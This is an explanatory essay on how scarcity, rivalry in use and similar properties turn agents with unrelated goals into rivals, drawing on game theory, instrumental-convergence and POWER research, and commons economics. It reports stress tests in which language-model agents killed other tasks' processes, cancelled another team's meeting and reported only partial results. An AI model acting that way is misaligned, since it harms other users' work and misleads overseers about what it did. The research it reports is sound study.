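# Which environment properties turn agents with unrelated goals into rivals

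## What it means for agents with unrelated goals to become rivals

In game theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. Some agents clash because their goals conflict, as those of two chess players do. Others have unrelated goals but clash because they need the same land, energy, food or computing power. Many agents with unrelated goals never clash, so the goals alone cannot explain why some do. Much of the explanation lies in their environment, and economists, scholars of war and AI researchers have each looked for the features of it that lead to rivalry.

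AI agents with unrelated goals can become rivals when they share a computer that has too little memory for both. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the memory used by coding agents, which are language models that write and run software. Memory use peaked at 4,060 MB on a task in a medical-imaging library and at 291 MB on a task in a network streaming tool. On a machine with 8 GB to spare, neither agent would affect the other. With only 4,096 MB available, their combined peaks of 4,351 MB would exceed the limit by 255 MB. The tasks are unrelated, and neither agent needs to know that the other exists. *ToolSched* (2026) notes that an agent inside one container, a sealed-off compartment of the operating system, is by default unaware of agents in other containers.

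The shortage may last only seconds, since the imaging task averaged 264 MB. But memory is hard to share even between bursts. In *TenonAgent*, Zhang, Xuan and colleagues (2026) traced an agent that still held about 150 MB after a burst of 469 MB, while it waited for a language model to reply. A computer can give an idle program's processor time to other programs, but not the memory that program still occupies.

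*ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a usable test for when sharing a resource becomes conflict. Suppose task A already occupies an amount C_A of the resource, task B needs C_B, and the total supply is C_R. A capacity conflict exists when C_A + C_B > C_R, or when running both tasks pushes B's performance below what it requires. Xie, Li and colleagues also checked the cause by experiment: B must succeed when the resource is free, run into trouble while A holds it, and succeed again once A releases it.

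Two agents have unrelated goals when neither agent's success is in itself good or bad for the other. They are rivals when each gains from the other having less access to a resource, and each acts on that incentive. The two coding agents on the small machine have this incentive as soon as their peaks in resource use collide, but they become rivals only if they act on it.

In stress tests designed to create a conflict, AI agents often interfered with another task to complete their own. Xie and colleagues gave 17 language models a new task on a machine where an existing task already held a resource the new one needed. The agents deliberately interfered with the existing task in 57.1% of runs, and in 44.5% they finished their own task while the existing one failed. In one run, GPT-5.5 was asked to start a training job, found a live program occupying the graphics processor, terminated it, and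 reported only that training was running. Deliberate interference was much more common when both tasks needed the same exclusive name or slot, such as a network port (84.0% of runs), than when they only slowed each other down (27.3%). Because the existing task was an ordinary program that could not retaliate, these results show one side's readiness to interfere, which is less than full rivalry.

### Opposed goals, like goals and different goals

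Two agents can "want the same thing" with or without having opposed goals. Two chess players who both want to win the same game have opposed goals, because the rules make one player's win the other's loss, and changing the supply of boards or pieces would not help. Two agents who each want apples for themselves have the same kind of goal, but one eating an apple is bad for the other only when too few are left. The coding agents have goals about different things, and both need memory only as a means to those goals.

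By the definition above, the apple eaters and the coding agents both have unrelated goals. The chess players do not.

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes a game called Gathering, in which each agent earns a reward of 1 for every apple it collects and nothing for knocking the other out of play. Any attack must therefore come from competition over apples. Because the resource is itself the reward, Gathering can show what happens once two agents need the same thing, but not why agents with different goals would come to need it.

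Harris, in a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, came closer to giving agents goals about different things by drawing two agents' reward functions independently at random. The separation was not perfect, because each reward depended on both agents' positions, so whenever one agent moved, the other faced a new set of rewards. One agent's moves could therefore help or hurt the other directly, though not consistently in either direction. The language-model tests of Xie and colleagues use clearly different tasks, but the opponent in them is passive.

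### From lower yields to attack

Agents that share a resource can interfere with each other to different degrees. In the mildest case, one agent's use lowers another's yield, as when two programs share a processor and both run slower. Nothing runs out, and neither program acts directly on the other.

Agents can run down a shared resource by harvesting too much of it, without aiming any action at one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) cites a 2024 benchmark called GovSim, in which groups of language-model agents fished a lake, grazed a pasture or managed pollution. The best of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

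Interference is an action taken to reduce another agent's access, such as blocking, removing or attacking it. As a rough test, an action is interference rather than overuse if it would make no sense without the other agent. Catching fish would still make sense with no other boats around, so catching too many is overuse, while sinking another boat is interference. Xie and colleagues made a similar distinction when they counted deliberate interference. They included killing the other task's process or knowingly deleting its files, and excluded accidental damage, waiting and cutting one's own demand.

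Some cases are borderline. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, had agents compete for cheap hours on graphics processors and let them pay a fee to move up the queue. Some agents repeatedly captured the cheap hours and pushed the others into slow or unaffordable service. This counts as interference, even though no agent attacked another, because paying to move up a queue only helps if others are in it. The paper lists "competitive resource overreach" as a separate risk, in which agents' combined demands on a limited resource cause congestion.

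Hammond and colleagues use the word "conflict" for all of this. They apply it to any outcome that could have been better for someone without being worse for anyone, provided the agents' aims are neither identical nor wholly opposed. That definition suits a catalogue of harms, but it is too broad for explaining what makes agents rivals. An emptied lake and a sunken boat would both count as conflict, though only the boat is evidence that one agent has turned on another.

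### Why a fight over resources need not be zero-sum

Competition for a fixed amount of memory is zero-sum in megabytes, but usually not in what the agents value. If a finished task counts as 1 and a failed one as 0, the result is (0, 0) when both coding agents try to use their peak memory at once and both crash. If one kills the other's process, the result is (1, 0). If one waits a few seconds, it is very nearly (1, 1). Waiting is close to a Pareto improvement on killing, meaning a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off, and it falls short only because of the brief delay. The streaming task can't use more than its 291 MB, so taking more would hurt the other agent without helping the task.

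Payoffs in game theory are utilities, numbers that represent an agent's preferences. *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer* points out that each agent's scale is arbitrary, so multiplying one agent's payoffs by 100 changes the sums but not the game. If every possible outcome is plotted with one agent's utility on each axis, the points in a truly opposed game fall on a straight line that slopes downward, and they still do after rescaling. The essay calls such games "completely adversarial" and passes on a reader's suggestion, "mixed-motive", for games that are neither completely adversarial nor completely cooperative.

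In a completely adversarial game, an agent gains from any harm to its opponent, but an agent whose goal is merely unrelated gains only if the harm frees up more than inflicting it uses up. Both amounts depend on the environment.

If two agents need the whole of one indivisible thing at the same time, their interests in it are opposed. Xie and colleagues built their everyday cases this way. In one, Qwen3.8-Max had to book the only suitable meeting room and cancelled another team's recurring meeting to get it. Even so, only the room at that hour was zero-sum, and someone consulted beforehand might have moved the team's meeting.

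### Markov games and the agents that learn in them

Listing outcomes in this way treats a clash as a single choice. Most experiments let it unfold over time in a Markov game, also called a stochastic game, which Shapley introduced in 1953. The state is a full description of the world at one moment, including where each agent stands and which apples are ripe. At every step, each agent picks an action and receives its own numerical reward. The state and the actions together determine the probability of each possible next state. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes, which may be only part of the state.

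An agent in such a game tries to maximise the expected value of its rewards over time,

V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, says how much the agent values reward one step later. Leibo and colleagues used 0.99 as their default, which makes a reward 100 steps away worth about 37% of the same reward now. With γ = 0.9 it would be worth about 0.003%. The number bears on rivalry because knocking out a competitor typically costs time at once and pays off later.

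In the model, two agents have unrelated goals when neither agent's reward depends on how much reward the other gets. They can affect each other only by changing the state of the world they share, for example by taking an apple or blocking a corridor.

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its policy by trial and error, repeating what has led to more reward. In independent reinforcement learning, several agents do this at once, and each treats the others as part of the environment. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that each agent's environment therefore keeps changing as the others update their policies, even if the rules of the game stay fixed. Leibo and colleagues describe their independent learners as boundedly rational because the agents don't reason about each other's learning. Such agents are useful for studying how surroundings affect behavior, since one that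 starts attacking can't be doing so out of spite or because of a theory about its opponent's plans. For the same reason, they are poor models of people, who can threaten, bargain and anticipate.

Theorists use a different standard, the Nash equilibrium. *Algorithms in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines it as a set of strategies, one per agent, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) cites Fink's 1964 proof that every discounted Markov game with finitely many players, states and actions has an equilibrium. The theorem does not guarantee that there is only one, that it is good for any agent, or that independent learners will find it.

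### Social dilemmas

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent is tempted or frightened away from the behaviour that would be better for all. In the simplest version two agents each choose once, to cooperate or to defect, and four payoffs describe everything. R is the reward each gets when both cooperate, and P the punishment each gets when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T, for temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. Leibo and colleagues, following earlier work, call the game a social dilemma when these conditions hold:

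- R > P: cooperating together beats defecting together.
- R > S: cooperating together beats being exploited.
- 2R > T + S: cooperating together beats an even chance of being exploiter or exploited.
- Either T > R, which they call greed, or P > S, which they call fear, or both.

The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each cell the first number goes to the agent choosing the row:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
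|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 4. Greed is present because T > R, and fear is present because P > S. Each agent earns a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. Each then gets 1, although both would get 3 if they cooperated.

The problem changes if either greed or fear is missing. Chicken (R = 3, P = 0, S = 1, T = 4) has greed without fear. An agent would like to exploit a cooperator, but it would rather give way than have both defect. The Stag Hunt (R = 4, P = 1, S = 0, T = 3) has fear without greed. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, and an agent defects only because it doubts that the other will cooperate. On the small machine, cooperating could mean waiting for free memory, and defecting could mean killing the other agent's process. An agent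 that defects out of greed wants to skip the wait, while one that defects out of fear wants to avoid being killed while it waits.

Real conflicts seldom come down to one choice, so Leibo and colleagues defined a sequential social dilemma, which consists of a Markov game and two separate sets of policies, one labelled cooperative and the other defecting. To test whether a game qualifies, a researcher pairs policies from the two sets, lets them play, and records the long-run payoffs as R, P, S and T. The game is a sequential social dilemma if these payoffs meet the conditions above from at least some of its states. The researcher also chooses the measure that determines the labels. If the measure is aggression, policies below one threshold count as cooperative, those above a higher one count as defecting, and some may fall in between. "Defection" can therefore mean overuse in one study and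 interference in another, and a finding about one may not apply to the other.

### Four properties of the surroundings

Four properties of a resource and its setting affect whether agents with unrelated goals become rivals. Rivalry in use means that one agent's use of the resource leaves less for others. Scarcity is how far the amount the agents could use exceeds the supply. Excludability is how easily an agent can keep others from using the resource. Reversibility of capture is how easily and how soon a resource that one agent has taken can pass to another.

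## Why unrelated goals can call for the same resources

The two coding agents shared only a computer, and both needed its memory. Agents with far more varied goals can end up in the same position because almost any goal requires resources, such as energy, materials or somewhere to work. Some resources serve a great many goals. The same electricity can run a hospital or a casino, for example. Some of these widely useful resources come from a common supply, so agents who want different things draw on the same stock.

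Researchers call the first two steps instrumental convergence. An agent's final goals are what it values for its own sake, and its instrumental goals are what it pursues because it helps with something else. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, trace the idea to Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that highly capable AI systems of almost any design would have incentives to preserve themselves, keep their goals unchanged and amass resources. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom refined this into a general thesis that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals, because these would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

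Instrumental convergence can explain why agents with unrelated goals want the same kind of resource, but they compete only if they have to get it from the same place and there is too little for both. For example, two mills on different rivers both need flowing water, but neither takes any from the other.

### An agent that does not care about a region

Omohundro and Bostrom argued in words. Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model of one agent in a universe divided into regions. Each region i is in some state sᵢ, and at every time step the agent chooses an action for each region. Its choices in a region depend on the resources it sends there. An action may use those resources up, return them or produce more. When the agent stops, it scores the final state of the universe by adding up the regions:

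U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ has the same value whatever state the region is in. If someone else lives there, their success is in itself neither good nor bad for the agent, so from the agent's side their goals are unrelated.

A "cheap lunch" is a plan for a region that has no permanent cost and at some point yields extra resources. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels take energy to make and later pay it back. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved three theorems:

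1. Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there is compatible with one of the agent's best plans. Then at least one best plan extracts resources from the region.
2. Suppose the extracted resources also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them. Then every best plan extracts resources from the region.
3. Suppose the agent does care about the region, but the difference between its best and worst states is worth at most Δu. Then every best plan still extracts resources if the gain elsewhere is more than Δu.

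To prove the second theorem, let u be the best score the agent can get from the other regions without outside resources. A plan that extracts nothing from region i scores at most u plus a constant for region i. A plan that includes the cheap lunch scores more than u plus the same constant, so extracting nothing is never best. In the third theorem, the region's own contribution can fall by up to Δu, so the gain elsewhere has to make up for that loss.

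A toy version called the Bit Universe shows how strong this incentive is. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit to flip a 0 to a 1. Its score is a weighted sum of the number of 1s in each region.

Suppose an agent faces two regions of four bits, the first with a weight of 1 and the second with a weight of 0. The first region starts as 0000. If the agent uses only that region, it can score at most 2, by burning two bits and flipping the other two. If it burns all four bits in the second region, it can flip all four in the first and score 4. Anyone who was using the second region then loses it, even though the agent has no hostility toward them.

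Giving the second region a positive weight would not necessarily protect its occupants, because the agent would then burn or set to 1 every bit there except possibly one, and the occupants might want some other pattern.

Critics of Omohundro's argument had suggested reasons why powerful agents might leave others alone. The physicist Frank Tipler held that the universe has plenty of resources elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that, even with richer supplies elsewhere, an agent would leave a nearby region alone only if extracting its resources used more resources than it yielded. They estimate that a square metre of land receives around 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and that living matter stores around 10⁸ joules of chemical energy per square metre. Other critics argued that trade and cooperation are convergent instrumental goals too. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent trades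 only while trade brings in more than force would.

Both replies depend on how much an agent gives up to take resources, and in the model it gives up unusually little. The agent acts in every region at every step, so stripping one region never distracts it from another. Only the final state counts, so delay does no harm. A real agent has limited attention and usually cares how long things take, so many resources that are worth taking in the model would not be worth its time.

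Nobody in the model resists the main agent, either. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the model can handle other agents only if the main agent has some general way to predict the results of its actions in regions that contain them. The occupant of the stripped region is therefore as passive as the ordinary programs that language models shut down in tests by Xie and colleagues.

### Does an agent pursue whatever would be useful to it?

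Bostrom argues from what would help an agent to what it is likely to pursue. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, treats these as separate claims and is much less willing to accept the second. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank if there were no chance of getting caught, because Thorstad also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Similarly, an agent with several goals may refuse to sacrifice one for another.

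Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Agents can become rivals over a resource while seeking far less power, since one can kill a neighbour's process without wanting to rule anyone. Some of Thorstad's objections apply less to this kind of rivalry. One is the "wise fool" problem, that theorists imagine agents clever enough to overpower humanity yet model them as too simple to weigh the reasons against doing so. It applies less here because an agent doesn't need to be very clever to kill a process.

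Thorstad raises two other objections that matter more here. The Bit Universe takes its weights as given, but human designers would presumably choose them and could give a high weight to the region where people live. Thorstad also cites evidence that existing AI systems can reproduce many human moral judgments, so we shouldn't assume that an agent will fail to see what is wrong with taking resources.

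Designers have strong reasons to make an AI system care about people, but weaker ones to make it care about a stranger's batch job on the same server. In tests by Xie and colleagues, agents were ready to interfere, which suggests that designers have not reliably made them care about such jobs, although the researchers designed those tests to produce conflict. Thorstad is right that indifference needs an explanation, but it is a fairly natural starting point between software agents working for different people.

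In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow challenges the thesis with a calculation. He assumes we know nothing about what a superintelligent agent called Sia wants, and represents this ignorance by assigning each possible world a random desirability. Each world's desirability has the same average, is equally likely to fall above or below it, and is independent of the desirability of other worlds. Sia then chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average desirability of the worlds that might result, weighted by how likely each one is.

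For any two actions, Sia is then exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second, even if one of them is "acquire more computing power". The difference between their expected utilities is a weighted sum of random numbers, each symmetric around the same average, so it is as likely to be positive as negative. Gallow does find that Sia has weaker tendencies to favour actions that leave less to chance, that preserve her present desires, and that allow more choices later, but he finds no general tendency to acquire resources. For example, if Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources on the way to the shop would delay her.

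The calculation compares actions or plans two at a time, which can hide a pattern across many plans. Suppose Sia has 20 plans, each equally likely to be the best, and 19 of them begin by acquiring computing power. Comparing any two plans favours neither, but there is a 95% chance that the best of the 20 begins this way.

Gallow uses similar reasoning to show that Sia favours future choices. In one example, Sia gets a different offer each day and must either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait. With five prizes and random desires, the first is Sia's favourite only one time in five, so Sia waits the other four times. Gallow denies that keeping choices open is the same as acquiring resources, or even as staying alive. If surviving a round of Russian roulette led to another decision, and playing safe ended the game, a Sia with random desires could favour the roulette. Whether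 resource-gathering plans outnumber the rest therefore depends on which options resources open up in that environment.

The result also depends on what Sia's desires can be about. Gallow lets them cover everything that happens, including which action Sia takes, so a random desire is as likely to concern Sia's actions as their outcomes. When critics on an online forum objected to the conclusion, Gallow replied that the assumption to challenge was this way of assigning probabilities to desires, and asked what should replace it.

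For agents that people give tasks to, one alternative is to assume that goals concern results. A person who asks an agent to train a model usually cares that the model gets trained. They care about the method if it is slow, expensive or forbidden, but they are unlikely to have random preferences about it. Goals of this kind make useful resources more attractive than Gallow's calculation implies.

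In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis for goals about final outcomes. In this framework, a situation gives an agent a set of lotteries to choose from, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. More power means a wider range of lotteries. Suppose a resource widens the range in every direction, so that the agent can shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. Then every agent that prefers some outcomes to others will prefer having the resource, because it can improve on its previous best lottery by moving some probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

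Suppose extra computing power raises an agent's chance of achieving whatever it chooses from 80% to 90%. If the agent values success at 1 and failure at 0, it would accept a risk of outright failure of up to about 11% to get that computing power, since 0.89 × 0.90 is just over 0.80. Tarsney proves more generally that such agents accept some risk to gain the more powerful position if the risk is small enough.

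Tarsney names money, energy and computing power as possible examples, but concedes that treating them this way "involves quite a bit of idealization". Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney also proves that no convergent instrumental goal can rank every pair of options an agent might face, and expects the thesis to predict behaviour best when agents have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

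Even an all-purpose resource stops being useful at some point. For example, extra memory doesn't help the streaming agent once it has enough for its peak usage. The argument for convergence is therefore good when an agent is short of a resource and can easily get more, but it is a poor basis for predicting that agents in general will take whatever they can.

### POWER, and a theorem about opposed goals

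All of these arguments concern one agent at a time. To study two, researchers need a measure of how well placed each agent is that does not depend on knowing its goal. Alex Turner and colleagues proposed one in 2021 and called it POWER, in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word. It is the average reward an agent could collect from a given state in future if it played as well as possible, taken over many goals it might have:

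POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

The reward function R represents a goal, and R(s) is the reward for being in state s now. V(s) is the largest discounted total reward the agent can expect from s onwards, including R(s). E is the average over randomly chosen reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward the agent gets whatever it does next, and the factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step.

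Suppose every cell of a grid has a random reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent stuck in one cell forever has a POWER of 0.5, the average reward of a single cell. If it could step into any of four cells and stay there, it would pick the best of the four, and its POWER would be 0.8. With nine cells to choose from, its POWER would be 0.9. More options give more POWER, but each extra option adds less than the one before.

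Stavrianos, in a project that Turner mentored, extended a simplified version of the measure to games in which several players each choose once. A player's POWER is then the best reward it could expect, averaged over its possible goals, if the other players kept to their present strategies:

POWERᵢ = E[max fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ)]

Here tᵢ is player i's goal, and fᵢ is the reward player i expects from action aᵢ, given how the others play. The maximum runs over player i's possible actions, and the average runs over its possible goals.

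In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to the same number c, so whatever one player gains, the others lose between them. Stavrianos proved that the players' POWERs in such a game add up to at least c, and that their sum equals c only when the players are in a Nash equilibrium.

The proof starts from the fact that a player's best available action earns at least as much as its present strategy, so each player's POWER is at least its present expected reward. Those expected rewards add up to c, so the POWERs add up to at least c. The POWERs add up to exactly c only if no player could do better by changing its strategy, which is the definition of an equilibrium.

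A coin game illustrates the difference. Two players each show a coin, and one point goes to Even if the coins match and to Odd if they don't, so c = 1. If both always show heads, Even gets 1. Odd is making a mistake, since it could get 1 by switching to tails, so their POWERs add up to 2. If both toss fair coins, neither can expect more than ½ whatever it does, and the total falls to 1.

Stavrianos uses the term power-scarcity for the general idea that one player tends to gain POWER at another's expense. In a constant-sum game, once players stop making mistakes, any increase in one player's POWER has to come from the others. That would fit the suggestion that agents begin to fight over resources only when they become advanced.

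The theorem does not settle what happens between agents with unrelated goals, because it covers constant-sum rewards, which make the players' goals completely opposed. It assumes the conflict that a theory of rivalry has to explain. The two coding agents, by contrast, can both finish their tasks. Stavrianos suspects that players with identical rewards have the largest possible total POWER, which would put them at the opposite end of a scale from players in constant-sum games. Unrelated goals would lie somewhere in between, where the theorem does not apply.

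### Two agents on a grid

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) investigated that middle ground by simulation in *Instrumental convergence* and the posts leading up to it. They placed two agents in a grid of cells, with H representing a human and A a powerful AI. H learned first, while A moved at random and so behaved like part of the environment. They then froze H's policies and trained A to do as well as possible against them. They repeated this for many pairs of reward functions and averaged the results to find each agent's POWER in every state. A's POWER was the value of its best play against the frozen H, and H's POWER was the value of its frozen policies against the trained A.

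The first grid was 3 by 3. Each agent could stand in any cell, including the one the other occupied, which made 9 × 9 = 81 joint states. The researchers compared the two agents' POWERs across these states with a correlation coefficient. The coefficient is 1 if each state is equally good for both agents, and negative if the states that are good for one tend to be bad for the other.

When the agents had identical rewards, the correlation was necessarily 1. H even had slightly more POWER with A in the centre and itself in a corner (0.921) than with the positions reversed (0.914), because A was better at pursuing their shared goals.

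With independent rewards, the correlation fell to about −0.5. H had the most POWER when it stood in the centre, where it had the most options, and A stood in a corner. It was now bad for H when A stood in the centre. The agents had unrelated final goals but tended to disagree about which positions were good, which Harris and simonsdsuo call "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

To find out how much agreement would remove the conflict, the researchers mixed the cases of identical and independent rewards. At a reward correlation of 0.2, for example, the agents had identical rewards in 20% of the draws and independent rewards in the rest. The correlation between their POWERs reached zero at about that level, so by this measure the agents' goals had to overlap a little to remove the conflict. The figure depends heavily on how the researchers mixed the cases, so it doesn't show how much agreement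 real agents would need.

The second environment was a maze with 31 cells and 961 joint states. The researchers ran it with short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) and far-sighted ones (γ = 0.99), always with independent rewards. They then added a rule that the two agents could not occupy the same cell, which reduced the number of joint states to 930. The correlations between the agents' POWERs were:

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
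|---|---|---|
| **Short-sighted (γ = 0.1)** | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| **Far-sighted (γ = 0.99)** | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The new rule eased the conflict between short-sighted agents and worsened it between far-sighted ones. Short-sighted agents care mostly about their next move, so both lost POWER when they stood side by side in a corridor and blocked each other, and both did better with some distance between them. In one pair of states, H was in the same place while A was either next to H in a corridor or further away at a junction. When the agents could overlap, H had more POWER with A in the corridor (0.680 against 0.653), because A had fewer options there. Under the new rule, H had more POWER with A at the junction (0.651 against 0.640), because A did not block it there.

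Far-sighted agents could use the rule to trap a rival. The maze had a dead-end corridor in its upper right corner. When H was inside and A was two steps from being able to close off the exit, H's POWER was low and A's was at its highest anywhere in the maze. Harris and simonsdsuo noticed that signs of this corridor blocking appeared quite suddenly as they raised the discount factor above about 0.9. Blocking, like knocking out a competitor, takes time right away but benefits the agent later.

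### Where the conflict on the grid comes from

Each agent's rewards depended on where both agents stood, so these results don't show that unrelated goals alone lead to conflict.

Suppose instead that each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, and that both agents could still share a cell. Neither could then affect the other. H's POWER would depend only on H's position and A's only on A's position, so the correlation across all 81 joint states would be exactly zero. The entire −0.5 correlation therefore comes from how the rewards linked the agents.

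The link made H and A compete over a shared setting rather than a stock of resources. Only one pair of positions could hold at a time, and A had more control over it from the centre than from a corner. Two people with unrelated tastes who share a radio have the same problem, because only one station can play at a time and whoever controls the dial chooses it to suit their own taste. Real agents also share settings, for example when two programs need different versions of the same software. But the experiment does not show agents with unrelated goals converging on energy, money or computing power, since the grid contained none of these.

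The order of training also put H at a disadvantage. H learned while A moved at random, and it could not adjust once A began to act with purpose. Some of H's lost POWER may therefore come from its outdated policy, a loss that an agent that kept learning could avoid. The researchers chose this design because, if both agents adapted to each other, there could be several Nash equilibria, and the POWER of a state would depend on which one they reached. They also found in early tests that A's behaviour during H's training affected the results fairly strongly.

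The first post in the series described the findings as "direct experimental evidence" for instrumental convergence.

Harris limited that description to the settings the researchers had looked at, and by the third post Harris and simonsdsuo were more cautious. They called their results "existence proofs", based on a handful of examples from hundreds of experiments, and said that a systematic study had not yet been done. An existence proof refutes the idea that agents with unrelated goals never come into conflict, but it doesn't show how often they do.

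Turner later added a separate warning to his website's copy of Stavrianos's post, saying that it is a misconception to treat reward functions as an agent's goals, because rewards shape a system during training without necessarily becoming its goals. The distinction matters little on the grid, where the researchers calculated the best policy for each reward function, but it matters more for language models, whose goals nobody can determine from their training rewards.

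Even taken at face value, most of the grid results show rivalry in only one direction. H did better when A had fewer options, but when the agents could share a cell, A's POWER hardly depended on H's position. A had learned to exploit H's fixed behaviour so well that it had little to gain from restricting H.

Corridor blocking is the exception, because there A was in the best position exactly when it could trap H. Blocking required a far-sighted agent, a maze with a dead end, and a rule against sharing a cell, without which H could have walked through A's cell.

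## Rivalry in use: when one agent's use leaves less for another

The cells of the maze were rival in use because the rules did not let one agent enter a cell while the other was in it.

In 1954, the economist Paul Samuelson defined a "collective consumption good", the opposite of a rival good, as one for which each person's consumption "leads to no subtraction from any other individual's consumption of that good" (quoted in the Mises Institute's *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*). A published proof fits this definition, since any number of mathematicians can use it without leaving less for others. An apple is at the other extreme, because once someone has eaten it, nobody else can.

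Samuelson chose these extremes deliberately. In a 1955 passage reproduced in KEI's *Social Goods*, he called his theory a "polar-case model" and argued that extreme cases often yield insight. In 1977 the political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom renamed the property "subtractability of use" and let it vary from low to high. Their 1977 paper also introduced the term common-pool resource. Cole and McGinnis define this in *Elinor Ostrom and the Bloomington School of Political Economy* as something that is rival in use and that people cannot be excluded from, or can be excluded from only at very high cost.

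Many resources become rival only as they fill up. Cole and McGinnis give the example of a golf course, where players get in each other's way only once there are more than a certain number of them. Similarly, an extra car slows the drivers behind it at rush hour but not on an empty road.

A radio channel can become so crowded that adding users reduces the total number of messages delivered. Suppose each transmitter sends in a randomly chosen tenth of the time slots, and when two or more send in the same slot, none gets through. A lone transmitter gets through in 10% of slots. With ten transmitters, each gets through in about 3.9% of slots, and together they deliver messages in 39%. With thirty, each gets through in 0.5%, and the total falls to 14%.

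Agents can share a stock even when the units they take from it are rival. Many boats can use a fishery at once, but a fish caught by one boat is unavailable to the others, and today's catch affects tomorrow's through the fish left to breed. Ostrom's *Reformulating the Commons* lists mainframe computers as common-pool resources alongside forests and groundwater; the units that users take from a mainframe are processing units. The memory that the two coding agents shared is rival in the same way, although it becomes available again as soon as a program releases it.

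### Rivalry, scarcity and overlapping needs

A resource can be rival in use without being scarce. Grass that one cow eats is gone for the others, but three cows on a vast pasture still have plenty. For the two coding agents, memory was equally rival on the large machine and the small one, but they could come into conflict over it only on the small one.

Two agents that share rival resources compete only when their combined demand for at least one resource exceeds the supply. Suppose a computer has 8 GB of free memory and a network link of 100 megabits per second. One agent needs 6 GB and 5 megabits per second, and the other needs 1 GB and 80 megabits per second. Together they use 7 GB and 85 megabits per second, so both run at full speed even though each takes most of one resource. Two copies of the first agent would need 12 GB and could not run together. Agents with different goals can therefore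 compete less than agents with similar ones.

Ecologists make the same point about niches, the conditions and resources a species needs. A bird that eats insects in the treetops can share a wood with one that eats seeds on the ground, although insects and seeds are both rival in use.

Agents that need different resources can still compete if one budget pays for both. If a company has $1,000 a month for both programs, each dollar it spends on memory for one leaves a dollar less for the other's bandwidth.

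### How a commons fails without a fight

When several agents need the same rival resource, they can ruin it without any hostility. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, attributed most problems of overfishing to the fact that the sea's resources "yield no economic rent". Rent here means the income left after every cost, including a normal return for the people and equipment involved. Where anyone may fish, new boats keep arriving until no rent remains.

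A small example shows how this works. Suppose that with E boats at sea, each lands a catch worth 20 − E, because every extra boat thins out the fish for all of them. Running a boat costs 4. Total profit is then

E(20 − E) − 4E = E(16 − E)

A single owner would run 8 boats and earn 64. With several owners, each has less reason to hold back. An owner with e boats who adds another gains about 16 − E from it, but loses 1 on each of the e boats already at sea. The owner ignores the losses on everyone else's boats, and so stops adding boats when e = 16 − E. With n identical owners, the fleet grows to 16n/(n + 1) boats.

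| Owners | Boats in total | Value of total catch | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 96 | 64 |
| 3 | 12 | 96 | 48 |
| 7 | 14 | 84 | 28 |
| 15 | 15 | 75 | 15 |
| Anyone may enter | 16 | 64 | 0 |

When anyone can enter the fishery, twice as many boats fish as under a single owner, but together they catch a third less and nobody makes a profit. This happens even though no boat rams another or cuts its nets.

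*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) made the argument famous with the example of a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal gains nearly +1 from selling it but bears only a fraction of the −1 from the extra grazing, because all the herdsmen share that loss. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined.

Hardin's figures need one correction, because if an extra animal brings in 1 and does damage of 1, the group breaks even. A tragedy requires the damage to exceed the gain. Suppose the damage is 4, shared equally among n herdsmen. The owner's net gain is then 1 − 4/n, which is −1 with two herdsmen, zero with four and +0.6 with ten. The group loses 3 in every case. More generally, if the damage is c, an owner does better by not adding the animal only when n is smaller than c.

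In Hardin's story, violence delays the pasture's ruin. The pasture can last for centuries while tribal wars, poaching and disease keep down the numbers of people and animals, and the ruin begins once life becomes more secure.

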